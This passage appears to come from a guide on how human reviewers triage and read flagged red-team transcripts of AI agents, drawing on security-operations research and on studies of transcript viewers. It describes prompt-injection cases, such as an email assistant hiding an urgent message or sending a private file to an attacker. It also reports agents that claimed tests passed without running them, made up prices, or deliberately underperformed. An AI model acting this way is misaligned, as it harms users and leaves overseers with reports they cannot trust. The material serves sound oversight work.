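The order of the steps and the share done by software vary between centres. At the university, analysts spent most of their time on enrichment, copying a value from one browser tab, pasting it into the next and waiting. Making the decision took a small part of the shift. Red teams should find enrichment easier, because they set up the tests themselves and can attach most of the context automatically.

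### Alert overload

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a University of Illinois supercomputing centre. The centre's nine-member security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although from 2020 a router handled some automatically. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% came from legitimate activity that matched a rule.

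Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period were also undetectable from network alerts. These figures come from one centre with an unusually open research network, and they exclude alerts from software on individual computers.

A red-team corpus usually contains a much larger share of real cases, because attackers are trying to produce them. The 1% base rate in the invented corpus is 100 times the rate at the supercomputing centre, but most of the invented scanner's flags are still wrong.

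Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, 14 of whom agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produced false positives. The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven centres. The 99% in their paper's title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that this share of alarms was false, and the team still had to check every one of them.

The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" both for false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, and for benign triggers, where the rule correctly detected something that the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, a rule may report an outdated version of Java on a computer that the company has decided not to update. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. This may help explain why analysts in an earlier interview study did not consider false positives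 a serious problem.

Overload can lead people to ignore a correct alert. In 2013, thieves stole customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool had found the malware before the theft, and a team in Bangalore had alerted staff in Minneapolis, but nobody there acted. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have distrusted the tool, but this is a guess about one incident.

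Fieldwork by Sundaramurthy and colleagues at three security operations centres in educational institutions linked burnout to management practices, such as how managers assessed analysts. Some centres judge staff by how many tickets (the records of alerts under investigation) they close. Reducing the number of alerts would not remove the pressure to close tickets.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists the habits that overloaded analysts fall into, such as suppressing whole categories of alert or reading only the alerts a tool marks as severe. Transcript reviewers could easily do the same.

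### Recording why a flag was closed

If reviewers mark every unimportant flag as a "false positive", nobody can tell whether to fix the scanner or the policy. The categories that Yang and colleagues use for alerts also work for transcripts, with one important change.

| Reason for closing | Example from a transcript | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The judge flags an assistant for archiving an email, but the user had asked it to | Correct the scanner |
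| Benign trigger | The model gives information that matches the scanner's criteria but that the policy allows | Write the exception into the criteria |
| Failed attempt | The assistant tries to send a private file to an attacker, but the mail tool crashes | Record a failure by the model, and test it again with a working tool |
| Real failure | The assistant sends the file | Find the cause |

Red-team reviewers treat failed attempts differently from security analysts, who can often close an alert about an attack that the firewall blocked. In four of the university's tickets, an AI assistant labelled incoming traffic malicious, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign because the firewall had already dropped the traffic. In red-teaming, the attacker is a colleague or a contestant, and the purpose is to learn what the model will do, so a blocked attempt still counts as a failure.

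### Merging flags into families

One intrusion can produce many alerts. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a server at the supercomputing centre through a misconfigured database, then used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. Yang and colleagues trace about 1,100 alerts to this incident, including 1,069 for the same kind of login attempt. Merging the alerts by server would have left one incident to investigate.

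Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, a tool that groups alerts preceded by similar events. An analyst then labels each group. In its makers' tests, DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by 90.53% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Ndichu and colleagues warn that an attacker could insert events to mislead it. This danger is greater in a red-team corpus, where attackers write much of the text that a program would use for grouping.

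Merging can also strengthen weak evidence. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak signals from alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected all 592 attacks with two false positives. Analysts could similarly give higher priority to a transcript that several scanners have flagged with moderate confidence. This works best when the scanners are of different kinds, since the same passage may mislead two model judges in the same way.

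Suppose the 1,170 flagged transcripts in the invented corpus belong to 140 attack families, each with at least three flagged members. If the analysts read three from each family, they read 420 transcripts in 42 hours and save 75 hours.

The saving is safe only if the members of a family have similar outcomes. Suppose a family has 40 flagged transcripts, all from attacks that tell an email assistant to mark a message as read. In 38 of them the message is an advertisement, and in the other two it is a bank's fraud warning. A reader who picks three at random has about an 85% chance of seeing neither warning. If the reader then closes the whole family as harmless, the results will omit two serious failures. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reader would need to open 31 of the 40.

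Splitting the family by outcome works better than reading more of it. If the tool records show that the message came from a bank in five of the 40 transcripts, including both serious ones, reading three of those five gives a 90% chance of finding at least one serious transcript. Analysts should also record whether they closed each transcript after reading it or because of its family, so that they can reopen the unread ones if a serious case turns up.

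### A priority score

Ndichu and colleagues cite several surveys that found it inadequate to rank security alerts by severity alone. They describe systems that also consider the importance of the affected computer, the user's past behaviour and reports of current threats.

A severity label is also of little use when too many cases share it. In the Dreadnode campaign against Llama Scout, software assigned severity by combining the type of harm with a score for how fully the model had complied. Dheekonda and colleagues report that it rated 232 findings critical. Reading those at six minutes each would take about 23 hours, and the label would not help a reviewer decide where to start. Reviewers can change a finding's severity or outcome on the platform, which then updates its totals automatically.

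A simple score can take account of the reader's time as well:

priority = probability of a real failure × severity / reading time

Suppose the analysts divide the 1,170 flags into three groups and estimate the probabilities by reading a few transcripts from each. Reading times now vary but still average six minutes. For a short chat, the score is 0.20 × 2 / 4, or 0.1 per minute (6 per hour).

| Group | Flags | Probability of a real failure | Severity (1–10) | Minutes to read | Priority per hour | Hours to read all |
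|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 690 | 20% | 2 | 4 | 6.0 | 46 |
| Longer chats | 420 | 9% | 5 | 7 | 3.9 | 49 |
| Agent runs | 60 | 7% | 10 | 22 | 1.9 | 22 |

If the analysts have 60 hours and follow the ranking, they read every short chat, 120 of the longer ones and none of the agent runs. They find about 149 of the 180 real failures among the flags, but none of the most severe, of which there are about four. More time would not help them find these until they had finished the longer chats, 95 hours into the queue.

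The result depends heavily on the severity scale. If the analysts decided that a failure in an agent run was 50 times as bad as one in a short chat, instead of five times, its severity would be 100, its priority would be about 19, and the agent runs would come first. Choosing between 10 and 100 requires a judgement about harm that the formula does not provide, so the people responsible for the system should agree on the scale before anyone sees the ranking.

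The probabilities can be wrong too. If a scanner gives a low probability to a kind of failure it does not recognise, nobody reads those transcripts, so nobody finds out that the probability was too low. Retraining the scanner on reviewers' verdicts would not correct this, because the reviewers never judged the transcripts they skipped.

Reserving part of the time for random reading gives every flagged transcript a chance of being read. Suppose the analysts spend 48 hours on the ranking and 12 on flags drawn at random from those the ranking has not reached. In those 12 hours they read about 80 transcripts, including about ten agent runs, and have a 53% chance of finding at least one of the four most severe failures. Over the full 60 hours they find about 147 failures, only two fewer than before. If they spent all 12 hours on agent runs, the chance would rise to about 96%, but they would have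 no check on the longer chats. The random sample could also include some transcripts that the scanner did not flag.

The formula also gives the fiftieth copy of a failure the same value as the first. That makes sense for intrusions, where each affected computer needs attention, but a red team learns little from more copies after the first few. Analysts can lower a family's priority each time they read one of its transcripts, as long as they have first separated transcripts with different outcomes.

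Whatever order reviewers use, they should report the share of the queue that nobody reached. Ndichu and colleagues call this the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody made a decision. In the 60-hour example without random reading, the rate is 31% (360 of 1,170 flags).

### Escalation and the time of specialists

First-line readers save specialists' time only if they close most cases themselves. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts at companies monitoring other organisations' networks tend to report anything suspicious, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. Transcript readers have the same incentive to refer anything suspicious if they expect blame for missing a failure but not for an unnecessary referral.

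In the invented example, suppose a specialist needs 30 minutes for each transcript that readers escalate. If readers escalate 10% of the 420 they read, the specialist has 21 hours of work. If they escalate 40%, the specialist has 84 hours, more than the 75 hours that grouping saved. A review plan therefore needs a separate time budget for specialists.

The reader should also send the specialist a specific question, with the relevant messages and the rule in doubt. A specialist can answer "Would this dose harm an adult?" in less time than it takes to review the whole transcript.

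### Language-model assistants in security centres

Vendors increasingly advertise AI that can do security work autonomously, but little research shows how practitioners use it, as Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*. Two field studies give some evidence.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% were about computer commands, typically what a command did, and 22% were requests for help with writing. The analysts rarely used the model to decide whether something was an attack. CSIRO, the Australian research agency, says the analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. The setup probably encouraged this, because GPT-4 had no access to the company's internal systems and analysts could not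 give it confidential data.

Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that could investigate an alert itself by reading the ticket, searching the logs, looking up addresses and drafting a report. It could not change anything in the centre's systems. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets. They reused at least some of its text in 98 (91%), but their verdict matched the assistant's in only 72 (67%), and they kept its recommended action in 74 (69%).

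Many of the differences arose because the assistant was undecided. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule, which had detected a type of network tunnel that students often set up. The analysts knew that students did this, but the information was not in any source the assistant could search. Red-team reviewers have similar local knowledge, such as that the passwords in a test account are fake, and they can add it to a model judge's instructions.

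The assistant also made errors that were harder to spot. The documentation for the Windows computer's alert linked to an example of malware, and the assistant reported that malware as though it were on the computer. In another case, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking where the address had come from.

Analysts used the assistant much more after the researchers made its evidence easier to check. In the first four weeks, the assistant described its search results in words and handled only three tickets. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages, and it handled the other 105 tickets over the next two months. The instructions and other things also changed during that time, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase. The equivalent for transcripts is to show the cited message next to the scanner's claim about it.

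Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30–50% of their time. This is weak evidence, because the comparison relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took without the assistant, and because they chose which tickets to give it. One of the three estimated that a routine ticket took eight minutes without it and a complex one 20 to 30, but took a median of 20.6 minutes with it, including interruptions.

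Faster work may mean missed attacks. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners in which relying too much on language models was a central concern.

### Why quick closure is a poor measure for red teams

An alert may concern an intruder who is still inside the network, so a delay can allow more damage. A red-team transcript usually records a finished test. Its review is urgent when the tested model is already in public use or an agent has affected real systems. Otherwise, analysts can take a day to work out why one failure happened.

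Security centres also do slow work. Yang and colleagues found that staff at the supercomputing centre detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigations that followed took 53 days on average. Reading transcripts to understand a failure is more like those investigations than like first-line review.

A correct verdict does not show that the reviewer understood the case. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a study in which 12 analysts at a European centre reviewed six real cases from their own workplace, with 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was true or false and to explain why. They gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 answers, but only 22 of those 60 included a correct explanation. In a case about ordinary traffic from software developers, 11 analysts gave the right verdict but only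 one explained it correctly.

The time limit may have made the explanations worse, and some analysts may have understood more than they wrote. A correct verdict may be enough for a security centre to close an alert, but a red team needs the explanation to fix the model. Counting closed flags would therefore reward the wrong work. A more useful measure would count the distinct causes reviewers identify and the fixes that work when someone repeats the attack.

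Some of what reviewers learn should be used to improve the scanner. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites a criticism that machine-learning tools for sorting alerts are "end of pipe" solutions, because they process large volumes of alerts without improving the rules that produce them. Improving a rule can be difficult, though. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a rule that looked for "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data. One customer sold a product called a drop table, and every sale raised an alert. The team could not switch the rule off, because it also detected real attacks.

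Red teams have an advantage here because their corpus does not change. They can rewrite the scanner's criteria, rerun it on all 20,000 transcripts and check that it still flags every failure they have confirmed. If the new criteria cut the false positive rate to 1% without missing any real failures, the analysts could read every flag in 38 hours, less than the 42 hours they would need to read three flags from each family in the original queue.

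## Reading one transcript: how the display changes what is noticed

The design of a transcript viewer determines what the reader sees first, what stays hidden until a click and what stands out in colour. Desmond, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agent Trajectory Explorer* that the raw record of an agent's steps is a poor format for human analysis, and several newer viewers are meant to address the same problem. There is fair evidence that these viewers help people answer questions about a run, but much less evidence that they help people notice a failure nobody has asked about.

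### Choices in a reading view

Each common display choice has a benefit and a drawback. The last column of the table shows how these apply to the email attack from the concealed-injection contest, in which an assistant hid an urgent message from its user.

| Choice | What it helps a reader do | How it could hide the email attack |
|---|---|---|
| Summary first | Grasp a long run quickly | The assistant's summary looks normal |
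| Folded tool output | Follow the conversation without pages of data | The planted instruction is in the folded inbox |
| Failed steps in red | Find crashes and errors | Marking the message as read worked, so it has no colour |
| Steps grouped into phases | See the course of a long run | The harmful call is inside a phase called "checking mail" |
| Links from claims to messages | Check a claim in seconds | The reader checks only what somebody has claimed |
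| Strict time order | See what the agent knew at each step | In a long run, cause and effect may be hundreds of messages apart |

The agent's own summary is the riskiest place to start. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents had done for real developers. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Many of these omissions are unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims. But some claims also had no support in the logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed, when the log showed only searches through the test files.

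An incomplete report was a weak warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. When agents departed from their plans, the sequence of steps in their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log. A reviewer who checks the report against the plan may therefore be reassured by a match even though the agent did something else.

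Folding tool output needs similar care in red-teaming, because planted instructions reach the agent through it. A transcript viewer could fold the output of the agent's own calculations and leave text from outside sources open.

Some viewers replace time order with a diagram of which steps depended on which. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) draws a link when a later tool call mentions something an earlier call returned, such as a filename or web address. It keeps these exact matches separate from weaker ones based on similar wording, so a reader can see which links are guesses. In the email attack, an exact match would connect the inbox to the call that marked a message as read, but it would not show that the text of a different email had prompted the call.

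Other viewers show the run against a pattern. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns runs by software agents into graphs organised by phase of work. The viewer in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) replays a web agent's screenshots turn by turn and marks where the agent's actions differ from an ideal path. Red teams seldom have an ideal path, but they could compare the run with one of the same task without the planted instruction.

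Links from a claim to its source help only if the reader follows them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment suggesting that access to sources can help people identify wrong answers, and another in which citations increased trust even when the sources only weakly supported the claims.

### What tests with readers have measured

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a chain of icons, with failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about short pieces of real runs, half with VibeTrace and half with the coding program's ordinary log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), Zhao, Sohn and colleagues asked eight people about longer runs, including how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. In *Atlas* (2026), Suh, Zhang and colleagues asked 14 researchers to review research runs, once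 with a chat log alone and once with a tree of the agent's decisions added. *ReTrace* (2025) compared two diagrams of a model's reasoning with the plain text.

| Viewer | What readers did | With the viewer | With the ordinary display |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | Answered questions about steps, errors and causes | 95% correct, 44 seconds each | 76% correct, 100 seconds each |
| AgentGUI | Looked up facts about a run | 93% correct, 90 seconds each | 80% correct, 145 seconds each |
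| Atlas | Rated how well they understood the agent's decisions | Median 6.0 | Median 3.8 |
| ReTrace | Summarised the model's strategy, marked on a three-point scale | Median 1.5 | Median 1.0 |

The gains in speed are large for such small studies. But VibeTrace and AgentGUI gave readers questions that specified what to look for, and AgentGUI also gave them guidance on where to find it. A reviewer of red-team transcripts starts without such a question and has to come up with one first.

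Another limit of red marks is that they reveal a problem only when it produces an error message. One VibeTrace user opened three steps marked red in a research task. The first, a temporary block on web searches, had done no harm, but the other two explained why the agent had never produced the page he wanted. When an attacker gets an agent to send a private file, the step succeeds, so it would not be marked red.

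In the Atlas study, both displays contained the options that the agent had considered and rejected, but people using the chat log often could not find them. The study's main results are the participants' own ratings, which do not show whether they caught more mistakes. One participant did catch a mistake during a week of free use afterwards. The chat summary had suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the decision tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

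A diagram can also be worse than plain text for some questions. With one of ReTrace's two layouts, readers were better at identifying when a model became confident in its answer than they were with plain text, but with the other layout they were worse.

### Transect and the 13-million-token run

Few people will read a 13-million-token run from start to finish. Transect, a program developed at UK AISI and described in October 2026, gives reviewers an outline of such a run with links back to the text. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate it on the research task mentioned earlier, in which the main agent delegated work 79 times. The agent had to write a machine-learning paper on detecting when changes in incoming data make a model less accurate.

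Transect numbers the main agent's 580 outputs and uses those numbers as a timeline measured in steps instead of hours. It stacks several layers of information above the timeline. Some show events taken straight from the record, such as the 57 messages from a human operator, the launch of each sub-agent, and the eight times the software condensed the agent's working context to save space.

A model judge, Claude Opus 4.7, adds the behavioural layers. It read each output five times, along with up to three outputs on either side, and each time chose one label from a fixed list of research activities, such as debugging or writing up. Transect displays the most common label and merges neighbouring outputs with the same label into a phase. A grey strip below darkens where the five labels differed. All five matched for 81.7% of the outputs.

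The timeline shows a long opening in which the agent sorted out permissions and tools, often with the operator's help. It then alternated between building and running tests, and finished by writing and reviewing its own paper. Self-review and writing used 10.7 million tokens in Transect's breakdown. The breakdown totals 14.5 million, somewhat more than the almost 13 million given elsewhere in the paper. Only two of the 580 outputs are labeled as forming hypotheses.

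Pilditch and colleagues do not conclude from this that the agent hardly thought about new ideas, although a reviewer easily could. Each output could have only one label, so the judge may have missed hypotheses that the agent formed while doing something else. The five readings also all came from the same model that ran the agent. Their agreement shows that the judge was consistent, but nobody compared its labels with a human expert's.

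Transect can also follow work from one agent to another. An added scanner found 922 cases in which one session opened a file that another had written. In one, a sub-agent that had been told to fix nine faults listed in a review opened that review. The record shows that it opened the file, but a reader would have to check its later edits to learn whether it fixed anything.

This could help a red team trace how a planted instruction passes between sub-agents through a shared document. The phases would help less with a single harmful action, which may be one step in a long stretch of routine work. The paper reports no test with readers, so it is unknown whether people find more failures with Transect than without it.

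### Three studies of people checking a web agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested how well people find an agent's mistakes. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots as it goes. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

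In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary display and could step in to help. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists. The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve answers were wrong. In six of those runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

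Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, and many concentrated on the final result. Some saw a problem but did not act on it. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway. Another read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although there were only two.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short text explaining the answer, with citations that linked to highlighted screenshots. The third was a checklist of what the task required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. The full log was always available too. Participants returned to finished tasks and judged whether each result was correct, incorrect or impossible to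 confirm.

| Display | Accuracy when the result was wrong | Accuracy when the result was correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages in the first column correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 right answers out of 23, so the ranking is less clear than it looks. Each display also had its own three tasks, and the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. Eight of the 12 participants had already taken part in the first study. People using the checklist took longer and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the checklist's advantage may come from that extra reading.

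The third study was a fairer comparison. The researchers built the checklist into the full log, so clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four results with this design and four with the ordinary log. Half the results were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and tasks, and set a soft limit of five minutes per task.

They report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. They count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

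| Measure | Ordinary log | New design | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People who found an error found it about 40 seconds sooner than with the ordinary log, although the interval for that difference includes zero. People who missed an error were more confident. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display, so the small gain in accuracy comes entirely from two correct results that people rejected when they had the ordinary log.

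The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real improvement. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the two displays. Reviewers of 1,170 flagged transcripts would not have time for that. Still, if the result holds for red-team reviewers, a team that adopted such a display because people felt faster and surer would not find more failures.

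### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong result, they most often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart for the aquarium task might show that the agent found the daily price, found the annual price and compared them. A careful person would take the same steps, and the flowchart would look the same whether the agent had found the youth price or made it up. The error is in how the agent carried out one step, and a summary of the process leaves out that kind of detail.

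Evidence on the screen can have a similar effect. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because every condition they could think of had a screenshot beside it. In the third study, the researchers deliberately kept the agent's own account, so a requirement had a green tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. They suspect that the rows of ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence, an example of the wider problem with showing people a machine's verdict.

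Removing the process did not suit people either. Several found the checklist hard to use because they could not tell where each item belonged in the agent's work. Others used the process to catch mistakes. For example, one participant worked out that the agent had skipped a check the task required, which was whether the writer of a review had a child. People liked the list of assumptions more because it showed them choices they might have made differently.

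These were everyday web tasks, and the agent's errors were not deliberate. A red-team transcript could be harder to judge because an attacker may want the run to look ordinary, though it could also be easier because the reviewer expects an attack and often knows its goal. For the email attack, a checklist could include "the summary mentions every urgent message" and "the agent changed nothing the user had not asked it to change". A reader who checked both points against the inbox and the tool calls would find the failure. A checklist works better for known failures than for new ones, because writing it requires some idea of what could go wrong.

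### Showing the model's reasoning

Many transcripts include the reasoning a model wrote before acting. This reasoning may contain the only sign of a failure, as it probably did for some of the deliberate underperformance in METR's tests. But it also reads like an argument for what the model did, and people are not very good at finding its flaws.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had inserted an error into most of the explanations. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with invented details, and only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the explanations with no inserted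 error.

Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", reduced the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but had almost no effect on how much participants said they trusted the model. Participants who agreed with the model's verdict also tended to report fewer errors. The cases were moral questions about pictures, which are very different from tool logs, and each participant judged only one, without training. The difficulty participants had in noticing omissions still matters, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction may never mention it.

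The layout of the reasoning also affects what readers notice, and readers are poor judges of which layout helps them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 people, using questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. They planted a single error in a known place in some of the reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding and locating the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on sound reasoning, and to high trust with little willingness to check.

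One cautious layout for red-team transcripts would show the request, the tool calls and their results first, and reveal the agent's reasoning after the reader has formed a view of what the agent did. None of these studies tested that order. A team choosing a viewer could test it with little effort by planting known failures in ordinary transcripts and counting how many of the failures readers find with each layout, instead of asking which layout they like.

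### Rare failures are easier to miss

Even with a good display, readers may miss a failure because they seldom see one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools, a task modelled loosely on airport baggage screening. They varied only how often a tool was present.

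| Share of pictures with a tool | Share of tools that people missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, people gave up searching sooner. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that they also demanded more evidence before saying a tool was present, so they made fewer false alarms and more misses. Their ability to tell a tool from other objects had not declined.

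The effect also appears among professionals. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared if people could correct their previous answer, which suggested that many misses were hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later confirmed this for simple displays, but people searching realistic baggage images still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Wolfe's group had more success with short retraining sessions in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. People then kept a better threshold for a while after targets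 became rare again.

It is less clear how far this applies to reading. The closest evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people handled 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 5% or 20%. But rarity can also make people stricter. In a study that Levari and colleagues published the same year, people decided whether to approve written research proposals, and they rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical proposals became rarer.

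Those results may apply to different kinds of failure. Finding a planted instruction in a long inbox is much like finding a tool in a suitcase, and readers may stop looking too soon. Judging whether a reply is offensive requires setting a threshold, and readers who see mostly mild replies may become stricter. Readers also have more time to reconsider during a six-minute reading than during a glance at a picture.

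If the miss rates from the tool experiment applied to the invented corpus, a reader of all 20,000 transcripts would overlook about 60 of the 200 failures. About 15% of the 1,170 flagged transcripts contain a failure. At the 16% miss rate measured for a similar prevalence, someone reading only the flagged transcripts would overlook about 29 of their 180 failures and find 151. The scanner and reader together would therefore have a recall of about 76%, compared with 90% for the scanner alone.

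Failures are easiest to miss in the unflagged transcripts. Only about one in 940 contains a failure, and a reader who expects to find none may well overlook it.

Review teams could easily copy the most promising remedy by having each reader judge ten already labelled transcripts before a session, five of them with a failure, and showing the right answer after each. At six minutes per transcript, this would take an hour, so short excerpts would be more practical. Colleagues could also mix a few known failures into the ordinary queue to measure directly how many each reader misses. They would have to include both subtle and obvious failures, and leave them out of the final count.

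### Reducing exposure to disturbing material

Red-teamers try to produce descriptions of abuse, violence and self-harm, which reviewers then have to read. Most research on protecting reviewers concerns pictures on social media. In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested greyscale and blurring with people doing live content review at Google. They measured the quality and speed of the reviews, and the reviewers' mood using a standard questionnaire. Turning pictures grey significantly reduced the emotional impact. Reviewers found fully blurred pictures difficult to work with.

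Blurring works better when the reviewer can remove it. In 2020, Das, Dang and Lease compared six designs with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, including some that let workers uncover a blurred picture when they needed to. These interactive designs reduced the emotional impact without making workers slower or less accurate. The workers judged pictures for only a short time, so the study cannot show whether blurring prevents lasting harm to people who do this work every day.

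Greyscale and interactive blurring both suit transcripts with images, such as the screenshots that web agents save. Greyscale does nothing for text, but a viewer could adapt interactive blurring by covering passages that a scanner has marked as graphic, labelling each with its subject and length, and letting the reader open them. The picture studies do not show how well this would work, because a moderator can often recognise nudity or blood through a blur but cannot read any of a covered paragraph. One sentence in that paragraph may determine whether the model broke a rule, so readers who judge by the label alone are in effect leaving the decision to the scanner.

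Having reviewers read fewer near-identical transcripts is safer for accuracy than covering the text. Lowering an attack family's priority as reviewers work through it, as suggested for the queue, also spares them repeated descriptions of the same assault. The planted cases that keep reviewers alert should come from milder material where possible, since each one adds to what they have to read.

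## Showing reviewers a machine's verdict

A transcript viewer can show a model judge's verdict, such as "safety failure, high risk", beside the text. A correct verdict saves the reviewer time. But any verdict can change what the reviewer decides, and then the human review is no longer an independent check on the judge.

### Two ways a verdict can mislead

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation without properly checking it, as when a reviewer accepts a flag on an email assistant without opening the inbox. Anchoring is a related effect in which people's judgement shifts towards the first answer or number they see. For example, a reviewer who opens the inbox and would have rated the harm 4 out of 10 might settle on 7 because the automated judge gave it 8.

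Readers who trust a verdict too much may accept a false flag (an error of commission) or miss a failure that the machine did not flag (an error of omission). In the invented corpus, the scanner raised 180 correct flags and 990 false ones. If readers recognised all 180 failures but also accepted one false flag in ten, they would report 279 failures, more than a third of them false.

Omissions are harder to notice, and a verdict of "no failure" gives readers another reason to skim. Omissions can also happen in flagged transcripts if a correct flag on one message draws attention away from a worse failure in another.

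### 71 students and a shopping assistant

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 university students to find failures in a simulated shopping assistant. Most had never done any red-teaming. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and about half had the help first.

Three programs helped the students. The first suggested attacks. The second, a detector, read each finished conversation and named the main type of failure, the message where it occurred and a risk level from low to critical. The third drafted a report. Students could change or reject anything the programs produced. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model as the shopping assistant, so the detector may have shared some of the assistant's blind spots.

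| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks, all students together | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attacks rated high or critical | 35 of 248 (14%) | 133 of 310 (43%) |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with help and six had a lower one. The other 35 had no successes either way.

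The detector flagged 275 of the 310 attacks that students made with help. Students chose the same failure category as the detector on 264 of those 275 and the same severity rating on 222. They submitted 150 of 160 reports exactly as the program drafted them. One student admitted that, when working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". One student said the detector had caught safety failures they would have missed, while another complained that it "wanted to over report".

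### What counted as a success

The study relied on the students' own conclusions about whether the attacks had worked, with no independent judgment. GPT-5.2 extracted these conclusions from each student's notes and final report. It was instructed not to form its own opinion, but also to count ambiguous notes as a success. In the sessions with help, most of the reports were unedited drafts from a program that had received the detector's verdict, so some of the conclusions credited to students may have been the detector's.

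The success rate also looks odd beside the flag rate, because the detector flagged 275 attacks but only 51 attacks overall counted as successes. If the students' conclusions were right, at most 19% of the flags were correct, which is close to the invented scanner's 15% precision.

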